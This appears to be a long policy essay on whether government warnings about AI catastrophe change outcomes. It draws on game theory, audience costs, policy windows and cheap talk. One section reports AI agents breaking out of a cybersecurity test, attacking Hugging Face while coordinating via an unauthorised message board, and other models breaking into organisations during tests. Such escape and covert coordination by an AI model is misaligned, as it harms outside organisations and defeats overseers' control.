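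A British ban would not bind companies in California. To address this, Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, proposed in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that the United States first ban superintelligence at home, then negotiate an agreement based on "trust but verify". Members would check one another's compliance and respond to any country that broke the agreement with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. Miotti thinks they could do so because advanced AI needs a large and conspicuous industry. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines TSMC needs. The data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images.

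This gives some smaller countries more influence than their AI companies alone would give them. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, signed both the September call and the Paris Call. But Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller chips to make monitoring much harder, perhaps within a few years, which would leave little time for countries to pass laws one after another. ControlAI has put its chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million a year. These are guesses, and ControlAI was asking for the money when it made them, though it could easily have given higher figures.

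### Momentum among governments

Finland's President Stubb looks first to other leaders, rather than lawmakers, to build support. When he and Støre launched their call in September, he told Politico that he hoped it would create momentum and bring more players into line, according to enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek account of the interview. He thought some kind of guardrails would benefit both China and the United States. He preferred a body within the UN system modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it involved the UN.

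Støre said in the same interview that he would be encouraged to see the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency take up the work. Ten weeks later, Burnham announced that he would use the G20 to do so. His announcement is consistent with momentum, but Britain was already due to chair the G20 and would have needed a theme for the year.

Stubb and ControlAI disagree about what a useful warning should contain. ControlAI wants politicians to talk specifically about extinction from superintelligence, because it thinks vaguer unease about AI will produce weak laws that don't address the main danger. Stubb said he and Støre were not alarmists. According to enikos.gr, the dangers he named were biological weapons made with AI, cyberattacks by autonomous agents, and killer robots, and the call does not ask anyone to slow down or pause. The text published by Finland's president also says oversight should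 not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which gave poorer countries a reason to sign.

A broad text attracts signatures more easily, but those signatures may mean less, as with the Paris summit statement of 2025. ControlAI's approach risks attracting fewer signatures, since a government can agree that AI is dangerous and still object to a sentence about extinction.

One exchange shows how quickly momentum can build among leaders who already agree. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that when he sent the proposal to Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister replied within ten minutes that Canada was in. reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek account of the story, adds that Carney was discussing AI regulation with Emmanuel Macron at about the same time and had proposed a global body for "technological stability". Carney would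 not have changed his mind about AI in ten minutes, so Støre gave him an occasion to act on a view he already held. That is useful, but it doesn't show that Støre could win over a doubter.

### How a warning could change what others do

Support of Carney's kind depends on people learning that others share their view. An official warning could help them in several ways.

Official acknowledgement could make it safer for other politicians to raise the subject. A backbencher who says that AI might escape human control risks looking like a crank to the colleagues and journalists on whom promotion depends. Once the prime minister has said it, the backbencher can quote him, and anyone who mocks the claim is mocking the prime minister too. This can work even if nobody learns anything about AI. But the protection covers only what the prime minister said. An MP who cites Burnham can safely say that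 AI may outrun human oversight, but cannot cite him in support of a ban, because he did not propose one. The effect also depends on party. A warning from a Democratic president might have made the subject harder to raise for Republicans who already distrusted the phrase "AI safety".

Official acknowledgement could also create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose AISI had posted its letter privately to every member of parliament. Each might have been worried but kept quiet, unsure whether the others had read the letter or taken it seriously. If most were worried but wrongly believed that few colleagues were, they would be in what is called pluralistic ignorance. When Burnham read from the letter in front of a committee and the cameras, MPs learned that their colleagues had heard it too. This matters most for actions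 that nobody wants to take alone, such as rebelling against a party whip or signing a treaty. ControlAI's public list of supporters has a similar use, because a lawmaker thinking of joining can see who already has.

However, a speech can be common knowledge without it being common knowledge that the speaker or the audience believes it. Everyone in parliament may know that the prime minister sounded worried but doubt that he is, or doubt that anyone else was convinced.

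Official warnings have their most tangible effect on agendas and budgets. When a head of government takes up a subject, the government usually assigns officials to it, and they keep writing reports and holding meetings after the speeches stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) list several steps that followed the warnings of 2023 in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. At Seoul in 2024, governments agreed to link their new testing institutes in an international network, and South Korea announced its own institute.

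Roussel and colleagues write that warnings by experts "triggered" this activity. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because ChatGPT's success could have led to both the warnings and the institutes. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which shows how easily a measure can be undone when it depends on the president who signed it.

AISI is a better example. Sunak's 2023 speech launched the institute, which outlasted leaders' interest in the subject and supplied the evidence for Burnham's 2026 warning. Sunak's ministers may have decided to create the institute first and written the speech to launch it, but the speech still committed them publicly to funding it.

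### Holding leaders to their words

A public statement might also bind the person who makes it. Political scientists have two main accounts of how this happens, one based on voters and the other on fellow governments.

James Fearon set out the standard version of the first in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). He modelled two states in a crisis, each of which can attack, back down or let the dispute escalate. The further a leader escalates in public, the more voters and rivals at home will punish a retreat, a punishment Fearon called an audience cost. This ties leaders to their positions. It also makes public escalation a signal of resolve to the other side, because a leader who was bluffing would be reluctant to risk that punishment. Fearon suggested that democracies could send these signals more easily, since their voters can remove a leader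 who backs down.

Applied to AI, the theory implies that promises commit leaders more than warnings do. If the G20 summit of November 2027 ends without Burnham's Manchester Compact, his opponents will be able to point to a named agreement that he failed to deliver on time. His statement that AI may soon improve itself has no deadline, and it is hard to say what would count as backing down from it.

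The evidence on audience costs is mixed. In survey experiments by Michael Tomz (2007), Americans read about a president responding to one country invading another, and they disapproved more of a president who threatened to intervene and then didn't than of one who stayed out from the beginning. Studies of real crises have found much less evidence of these costs. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard concluded in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to commit them to act, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches earlier words. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had much effect on the outcomes.

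If voters seldom punish a leader for retreating from a threat of war, they are unlikely to punish one for retreating from a warning made at an AI summit. Few leaders, if any, seem to have lost votes when the warnings disappeared from joint statements in 2025. By then Sunak and Biden had also left office, and their successors had not made the earlier warnings themselves.

A leader can sincerely warn about AI without taking on a difficult commitment. At Slush, a technology conference in Helsinki, Stubb called AI perhaps the riskiest technology in history. He said he had at first been sceptical of the EU's AI rules but now saw them more favourably, according to ETN's *Stubb uskoo Suomen nousevan tekoälyinfran suurvallaksi*. In the same discussion he said that Finland could become a great power in AI infrastructure, with about 50 data centres and another 150 planned. His statements were consistent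 because the September call included no request to build less. Without such a request, however, an audience in Finland has very little basis for criticising him.

Frank Schimmelfennig described the other mechanism, which he called rhetorical entrapment, in *The Community Trap* (2001). During the 1990s several members of the European Union had reasons to keep out the poorer democracies of central and eastern Europe, which would compete for farm and regional subsidies. But they had declared for decades that their union was open to every European democracy, and the applicants and the members that supported them quoted those declarations back. The reluctant governments could delay and haggle over terms, but they could not oppose enlargement outright without looking like hypocrites to the other members. Eight former communist countries joined in 2004.

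Voters played little part in that outcome. The reluctant governments were constrained by their standing among states they had to keep working with, and they had made statements specific enough to quote. Some of the September signatories are in a similar position. They have called for mandatory testing before release, so they would find it awkward to oppose a testing requirement in Brussels or at the UN. The United States and China belong to no comparable community on AI. According to reporter.gr, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control the technology, so critics have no such promise to hold him to.

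### When a warning changes the best choice

So neither voters nor other governments are likely to persuade the US or Chinese government to abandon a race that each hopes to win. A warning could still matter if it changed how much harm to themselves the two governments expect from the race. Roussel and colleagues modelled this in May 2026. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call for a ban on superintelligence in 2025. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

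In their model, two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*. *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −*C*, and *C* may be larger than 1 because extinction could be worse than victory is good. A winner loses control 15% of the time if it raced, a rate based on surveys of AI researchers, and never if it paused. Racing raises a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on the gap in capability between the two states and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

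Each state should switch from racing to pausing once *C* passes a threshold. For equally capable states, with *s* as the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), the threshold when the rival pauses is

*C* = ½ × *W* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) − 1.

With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, this threshold is about 1.6. The corresponding threshold when the rival races is about 8.9. If both states put *C* below 1.6, both race, which in the paper's terms is Preemption. If both put it above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). In between, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race (Trust). In a fourth world, Subversion, one state is far enough ahead to pause, while the other races in the hope of overtaking it.

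A simpler game with invented numbers shows why the middle range matters. Two powers each choose to race or hold. Leaving the danger aside, a power that races alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both hold, each gets 6, and if both race, each gets 3. If either races, both also lose *L*, the harm they expect from losing control of AI. The table gives one power's payoffs when *L* is 2 and when it is 5.

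| | Hold, *L* = 2 | Race, *L* = 2 | Hold, *L* = 5 | Race, *L* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival holds | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Rival races | −2 | 1 | −5 | −2 |

When *L* is 2, each power does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each, though both would get 6 if they held. Trust would not help, because each would race even if it were certain that the other would hold. When *L* is 5, a power that expects its rival to hold does better by holding, which gives it 6 rather than 5. If it expects its rival to race, it should still race, because racing gives it −2 and holding gives it −5. A warning that raised *L* from 2 to 5 in both capitals would therefore make it rational for both to hold, provided each trusted the other to do so. The change comes at *L* = 4, where racing against a power that holds stops being the better choice.

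If *p* is the chance that the rival holds, holding is the better choice when *p* is greater than 3/(*L* − 1). A power must be more than 75% sure that its rival will hold at *L* = 5, more than 50% sure at *L* = 7, and more than 33% sure at *L* = 10. So a graver warning, if both sides believe it, keeps helping after the first change because it lowers the trust each side needs.

In this small game, holding is never the best reply to racing, however large the loss, because the danger is the same whether one power races or both do. Roussel and colleagues do find a large enough loss, 8.9 in the case above, because in their model a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, nobody loses control.

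The result depends on both powers believing the warning. Suppose one thinks *L* is 5 and the other thinks it is 2. The unconvinced power will race whatever the other does. The convinced one can see this, so it races too, and by its own estimate ends up with −2. Convincing only one power therefore doesn't prevent the race. Even if both are convinced, each must also know that the other is, so a public and credible statement might achieve more than two secret intelligence reports.

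Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as an objective cost that is the same for both states, and leave differing beliefs to future work. They argue separately that the perceived cost is rising, citing expert letters, polls (in one, 43% of respondents worried about AI causing extinction), and the AI safety institutes founded after the Bletchley summit. Most of this evidence is Western and dates from 2023 and 2024. They omit the retreat of 2025 and cite almost nothing on what Chinese leaders believe.

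The model also implies that a warning could make a pause harder to reach. When σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, so that states are less sure what it would take to build superintelligence, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Uncertainty encourages pausing because a sprint is less likely to decide who wins. But AISI's officials told Burnham that recursive self-improvement had come a lot closer. Governments that believe this may fear a loss of control more, but they may also become more confident that somebody can build superintelligence. Two states that put *C* at 3 would both pause when σ is 0.2. If the warning lowered σ to 0.1 and left *C* unchanged, whether they paused would depend on whether they trusted each other.

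Outsiders cannot easily tell which game Washington thinks it is in. According to reporter.gr, Støre said he hears the American president say that only beating China matters. A government that put *L* at 2 would talk like that, but so would one that put it at 5 and thought China was less than 75% likely to hold. The first government needs a more convincing warning, while the second already believes the warning and would have more use for inspectors in Chinese data centres.

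## The case that interests and crises decide, and statements follow

Governments may warn about AI only after a disaster has alarmed the public, or after ministers have worked out that a rule would cost foreign companies more than domestic ones. If so, official warnings help historians date a change of policy, but the outcome would have been much the same without them.

Interests explain much of what has happened since 2023. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses. China cannot accept inspections that would open its confidential models and training methods to outsiders. Smaller economies want access to the technology and have little interest in strict rules. Companies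 also reach officials more easily than their critics do. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society, according to a lobbying watchdog's figures cited in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum essay.

The signatures on the September 2026 call fit this account. Most of the companies that would have to submit to mandatory testing are American or Chinese, so the twenty signatory countries were asking for a rule that would mainly burden others. Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, came close to saying so when he told the broadcaster NRK that there was no other solution with a few companies in a few countries holding the research frontier, as Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) reported in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*. The signatories may be sincere, but their signatures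 are weak evidence of what a government with a frontier AI company to protect would do.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of why governments act on a problem when they do. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he spent four years interviewing officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on health and transport in Washington. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics, which he called streams, develop largely independently of one another.

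Officials start to treat a condition as a problem when a statistic worsens, a programme fails or a disaster happens. Specialists in universities, agencies and pressure groups draft proposals and criticise one another's, often for years, and the proposals that survive look workable and affordable. Politics changes with the national mood, elections and pressure from organised interests. A policy window opens when an urgent problem or a political change creates a chance to adopt a prepared proposal. Someone has to connect the problem, the proposal and the politics, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They often already have a favourite solution and are waiting for a problem to attach it to. Some windows open on schedule, for instance when a law comes up for renewal, and others open by accident. Most close quickly, because people think they have dealt with the problem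 or turn their attention to something else.

Kingdon gave officials a larger role than Joseph Overton's colleagues did. He found that the president and his appointees did more than anyone else to decide which problems the government took up, while specialists out of public view mostly shaped the choice of proposals. A speech by a head of government can therefore push AI up the agenda, but it cannot make up for a missing proposal or overcome a hostile legislature.

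In *After Disaster* (1997), the American political scientist Thomas Birkland described a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group, or shows that they could suffer worse harm. The public learns of it at almost the same time as policymakers, so officials have no time to manage the news, and people who had been trying to change policy without success get an opening. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, Congress took less than eighteen months to pass an oil pollution law that it had failed to agree on since the 1970s.

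### Waiting until inaction costs too much

Wilkinson and colleagues applied these ideas to AI in March 2026, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face. They argue that better summits and clearer principles will not end the deadlock, and that rapid progress may become possible only when "the costs of inaction become too great". A crisis could make rapid progress possible by forcing governments to decide quickly and weakening those who would normally block a decision. Their examples include financial markets freezing after a chain of AI failures, and a failure showing that people had less control over a model than they assumed.

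They expect only some crises to help, and they compare three to find out which. The financial crisis of 2007–08 struck all the major economies at once. Regulators understood how the damage spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. Stricter international rules on bank capital followed, along with a new body, the Financial Stability Board, to oversee the system.

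In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but very little changed internationally, because no institution had the jurisdiction or a plan. COVID-19 was far worse, with more than 7 million deaths by official counts. Governments quarrelled over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the agreement they eventually adopted left much of its most important guidance non-binding.

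The paper concludes from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if nobody can deny the harm and it falls on all the major powers equally. It also helps if the public already trusts the relevant experts and a coordinating body already exists.

The comparison helps distinguish between crises, but it does not show that governments rarely agree on rules through foresight alone. All three cases begin with a crisis, so none could have shown governments acting without one. A study of how often foresight succeeds would have to start from a list of international agreements and check what preceded each. Only one of the three crises led to strong international rules, so a crisis is not enough to produce them.

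### Why a promise to hold back tells a rival nothing

If two governments both feared AI but neither had reason to believe the other, interests and crises would still matter more than their statements. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and is not bound by it. Micaelsen faced this objection on air the day Norway launched its call. Asked what an appeal changes, he replied with a phrase that means roughly "you may well ask", then said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic means it had.

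Robert Aumann made the objection precise in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). His argument applies to the earlier example of two powers that each expect to lose 5 if someone loses control of AI. If both hold, each gets 6, and neither could do better by racing. Even so, the rival learns nothing from a promise to hold, because a power would make that promise whether it meant to hold or race. A power that means to race gets 5 if its rival holds and −2 if its rival races. One that means to hold gets 6 if its rival holds and −5 if its rival races, so in both cases the power wants its rival to hold and will promise to hold too.

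Warnings have the same weakness, because a power that plans to race gains if it can frighten its rival into holding. Suppose such a power privately expects to lose only 2. It gets 8 if its rival holds and 1 if its rival races. Officials in Beijing who hear an American president describe AI as a threat to humanity could reasonably wonder whether he is trying to slow them down.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin took Aumann's logic seriously in *Cheap Talk* (1996) but suspected that talk would often help anyway. If the rival believes a promise to hold, the speaker gets 6 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it, so a speaker who expects to be believed has no reason to lie.

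Experiments give some support to each side. Gary Charness (2000) had students play games of this kind and found that messages were quite effective when senders wrote them before choosing what to do, but much less effective when senders chose first. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton (2001) found that messages did less to bring players to the better outcome in games with the feature Aumann described than in games without it. Governments in an AI race are probably more like Charness's senders who chose first, because a state already building data centres has made part of its choice before it says anything.

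A promise becomes informative when breaking it carries a heavy penalty. Suppose a power arranges to lose 4 if it races, perhaps by agreeing in advance to trade sanctions. If its rival holds, the power now gets 1 from racing and 6 from holding. If its rival races, the power gets −6 from racing and −5 from holding. It will therefore hold whatever the rival does, and the rival can work this out. Any penalty above 3 has this effect.

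Verification makes it harder to race in secret. If inspectors would detect a sprint early enough for the rival to start its own, the power that sprints can expect −2 instead of 5, compared with 6 for holding. A step that is hard to reverse, such as dismantling a data centre, also shows that a power is sincere. But taking such a step alone is dangerous, because if the rival is unworried and races anyway, the power that disarmed gets −5, the worst result in the example.

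The official statements of 2026 included very little of this kind. The September signatories asked for verification without submitting to any, and Burnham offered other countries AISI's expertise. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI offered more that month, when both committed to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. Outsiders could check whether the companies kept this commitment, but access still depended on the companies' consent. Days before these commitments, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI.

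### The shocks and statements of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face raised the alarm, and OpenAI then traced the attack to its own agents. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

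OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later made other disclosures, according to an opinion article on the progressive site Common Dreams. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests that dated back to April. The break-ins had no political effect while nobody outside knew about them, which supports Birkland's point that the public has to learn of an event before it can change the agenda. It also means that a company can delay the response to an accident by hiding it.

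Heads of government seem to have said little about the Hugging Face attack for several weeks. Then, in the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the developers of AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Common Dreams reported 153 million views in a day and a half. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at above 10%. On 9 September Burnham told the House of Commons that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safe. A few days later Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow down, which Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed.

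Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told a news agency that warnings from the heads of three AI companies had led him to contact colleagues abroad about how to respond, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (16 September 2026). He said the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Five days after the article appeared, he and Alexander Stubb launched their call.

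The call, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, gives two reasons: AI systems that got round the safeguards in tests and entered real computer systems without permission, and warnings from scientists and executives. Its initiators also cited the Hugging Face attack to show why the matter was urgent, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico. Støre emphasised the warnings. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) says he told the Norwegian outlet VG that the initiative responded to concerns expressed by people at AI companies.

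Burnham's stronger warning, on 30 November, followed a cyberattack in Britain. The attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline the previous week, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators did not yet know who they were, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He also said that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* noted that he gave no breakdown of these reports.

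The Financial Times judged that AI had seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it took the attack and AISI's letter to get him exercised about it. The Week reports both views in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

In each case the shock came first and the leader referred to it, much as the events-first account predicts. But the September call came ten weeks after the agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Støre picked up the telephone in response to a warning from executives, though not an official one. The attack may have influenced him indirectly, because Amodei cited it in his essay and wrote that a more capable swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage. The timing also mattered, because world leaders were about to gather in New York for the UN General Assembly, the kind of scheduled opening Kingdon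 described.

The order of events is also weak evidence that incidents prompt statements, because by the autumn of 2026 break-ins were so frequent that almost any statement about AI would have followed one. The first round of warnings is a better test, since leaders spoke of catastrophe in 2023, when no comparable incident had happened. Someone who thinks events decide could answer that ChatGPT was the event, or that those warnings faded by 2025 because there was no crisis to hold attention. The second answer is plausible, but anyone who gives it accepts that leaders can issue a warning without a crisis.

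The strongest evidence that governments act on interests, whatever they say in public, comes from Washington. On the weekend before the September call, Donald Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that American and Chinese economic officials discussed setting up a channel for concerns about AI the next day. Axios reported on 25 September that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue. The two powers that matter most to any treaty had begun to talk while the American president was publicly rejecting guardrails, although a dialogue is still far from a binding rule.

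The Hugging Face attack was unlikely to produce a treaty by the criteria of Wilkinson and colleagues, because it killed nobody and damaged one company rather than all the major powers. They describe how Britain changed its own arrangements after WannaCry while very little changed internationally. Much the same happened in the autumn of 2026, when Burnham set up a cabinet committee and the joint texts were not binding.

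### What a crisis is used for

People who value early warnings can accept most of this. They reply that a crisis creates pressure to do something without determining what is done, and that earlier statements may shape that choice.

Birkland's research on disasters suggests that the response to a crisis depends partly on earlier preparation. In the United States, an organised community of scientists and engineers worked on earthquakes, and brought Congress research and proposals for reducing the damage next time. No comparable community worked on hurricanes, and the hearings after them dwelt more on relief for victims. Preparation also mattered after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986. Within five months, governments adopted conventions on early notification of accidents and on emergency assistance. They could act that quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency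 had already published guidelines on both subjects.

Wilkinson and colleagues agree that preparation matters. They write that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones, so they want governments to keep draft treaties ready. States would settle each draft's scope, main obligations and "red lines" for unacceptable risks in advance. They would write it in sections that could be matched to the crisis, and would rely where possible on existing enforcement bodies. The paper also recommends giving institutes such as AISI a formal role in emergencies. It calls the whole approach "second-best" because governments would do better to agree before anyone is hurt.

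Burnham's warning is the best recent example of preparation affecting how a leader used a shock. Criminals or a foreign state had apparently used AI to attack a government department, which has no obvious connection with AI that improves itself. The natural response was advice on cybersecurity, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave some when he suggested that people open a second bank account. Burnham instead talked about recursive self-improvement and human control, subjects he took from AISI's letter. Without AISI, which Rishi Sunak had launched three years earlier, the same attack might well have led to a speech only about computer security. However, Sunak had given the institute staff and money as well as announcing it, so the example supports building institutions early more than issuing warnings early.

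Others could still have used the attention for different purposes. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, which appeared shortly before the Hugging Face attack, says that Anthropic's release of a powerful new model had opened "a brief window of attention", but that policymakers were worried about the wrong risks. The writer's team searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance and found the term "cyber" in 518 and "takeover" in one. The writer runs an advocacy think tank and admits the conflict of interest, and organisations that answer consultations may not think as ministers do. Still, an official who sees AI mainly as a cybersecurity problem would probably conclude from a break-in that computers need better security.

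The US Congress had rival proposals to choose from. On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress proposed a bill to require independent evaluation of the most advanced models and prompt reports of serious incidents. They had probably begun drafting it before the attack. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that the Speaker of the House then sent members home to campaign for the midterm elections, over the objections of more than 100 Democrats, so the opportunity to act may have begun to pass before Congress could choose.

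One way to test whether earlier statements matter is to compare countries that suffered similar shocks but whose governments had said different things beforehand. A crude comparison is possible because news of the Hugging Face attack reached every capital. Ten of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration (36%) signed the September call, compared with ten of the other 165 UN members (6%). But Britain had chosen its Bletchley guests partly for their interest in AI, so those countries might have signed in September even without the declaration. Norway and Finland, which started the call, had not been among the 28.

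A fairer comparison would look at what governments in countries with similar wealth and AI industries propose after an attack like the one on Britain's pensions ministry. If governments that had never warned of catastrophe called for testing and human control of AI as readily as those that had, the earlier statements would have made little difference. If the governments that hadn't warned called only for stronger passwords and more cybersecurity staff, the statements, or the institutions founded alongside them, would deserve some of the credit for the other governments' proposals.

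## The case that official warnings of catastrophe do harm

Some critics say that official warnings of catastrophe do harm by helping AI companies avoid regulation, handing the subject to security agencies, committing governments to policies too early, or using up trust that governments will need later. Some of these charges conflict. A warning that helps companies escape regulation is unlikely to also push the same government into regulating too early, so evidence for one charge can count against another.

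### Whether warnings serve the AI industry

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, argues that AI executives make documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small by announcing that their products could one day wipe out civilisation. These warnings also imply that only the makers can control the technology. He argues that this reverses the tobacco industry's strategy. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies responded to the evidence against smoking by deciding to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. Even the nuclear power industry, he notes, always played down its potential for catastrophe.

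His main example of an official warning is Ursula von der Leyen's speech of September 2023. Seconds after reading the sentence about extinction, she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He thinks the executives probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it, rather than planning this in secret.

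This argument relies on the order of events as much as the hopeful accounts of treaties do. France, Germany and Italy had commercial reasons to resist the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Those are the rules that deal with systemic risks, so people worried about catastrophe had reason to defend the law that Kayser-Bril thinks their warnings undermined.

Andy Burnham's conduct in November 2026 is better evidence for the charge. Before the warning, he called Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis and asked them what governments should be doing, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Afterwards he asked AI companies to be transparent but did not announce a law requiring it. A prime minister who consults company heads about both the danger and the remedy is open to their influence, even if they are sincere. However, a company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, and AISI, which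 sells no AI, gave Burnham much the same warning.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Kayser-Bril also assumes that attention to one danger draws attention away from others. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report that researchers who study bias and discrimination accuse those who study extinction of trying to "hijack" the conversation and divert regulators and funders. They add that those who study extinction dispute that there is an imbalance, and that both groups support many of the same policies.

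Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether narratives about existential risk distract the public from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants saw either no headlines or five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

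The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
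| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Reading headlines about extinction made people more worried about it but did not consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Whichever headlines they saw, people rated these harms as more likely than existential risks.

The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the only result that supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after adjustment (*P* = 0.051) and disappeared in the larger third study. But half the people in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, so Hoes and Gilardi did not repeat the test in Britain, whose government has issued some of the strongest warnings. Participants in the third study also rated all the outcomes, not just one of each kind as in the second, and reading the longer list may have reminded them of present harms.

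The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich summary, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

Her caution matters because the experiments measured what people thought just after reading headlines. Those readers could worry about extinction and deepfakes at once, but a minister who spends a parliamentary session on one bill may have no time for another. According to Computer Weekly's *Experts call for government to look beyond AI safety*, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had helped develop Britain's 2021 AI strategy, told a House of Lords committee in October 2023 that the government was largely focused on the coming Bletchley summit, that its AI Council had gone, and that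 safety in this sense "isn't as important as regulating facial recognition". She was one witness with strong views, and nobody can say whether ministers would have regulated facial recognition without the summit. Finding out whether warnings displace other work would require comparing the bills, committee hearings and officials assigned to present harms before and after each warning.

### Securitisation

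Some critics of official warnings worry more about who takes charge of the harms than about which harms get attention. They draw on the theory of securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security* (1998). Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes securitisation as starting when a powerful actor, usually a government, declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", such as the state, the economy or the climate. This declaration is only a securitising move. Securitisation succeeds if the relevant audience, which may be the public or other elites, accepts both the threat and the need for measures outside the normal rules. Until then, the issue remains open to debate and subject to the usual political procedures.

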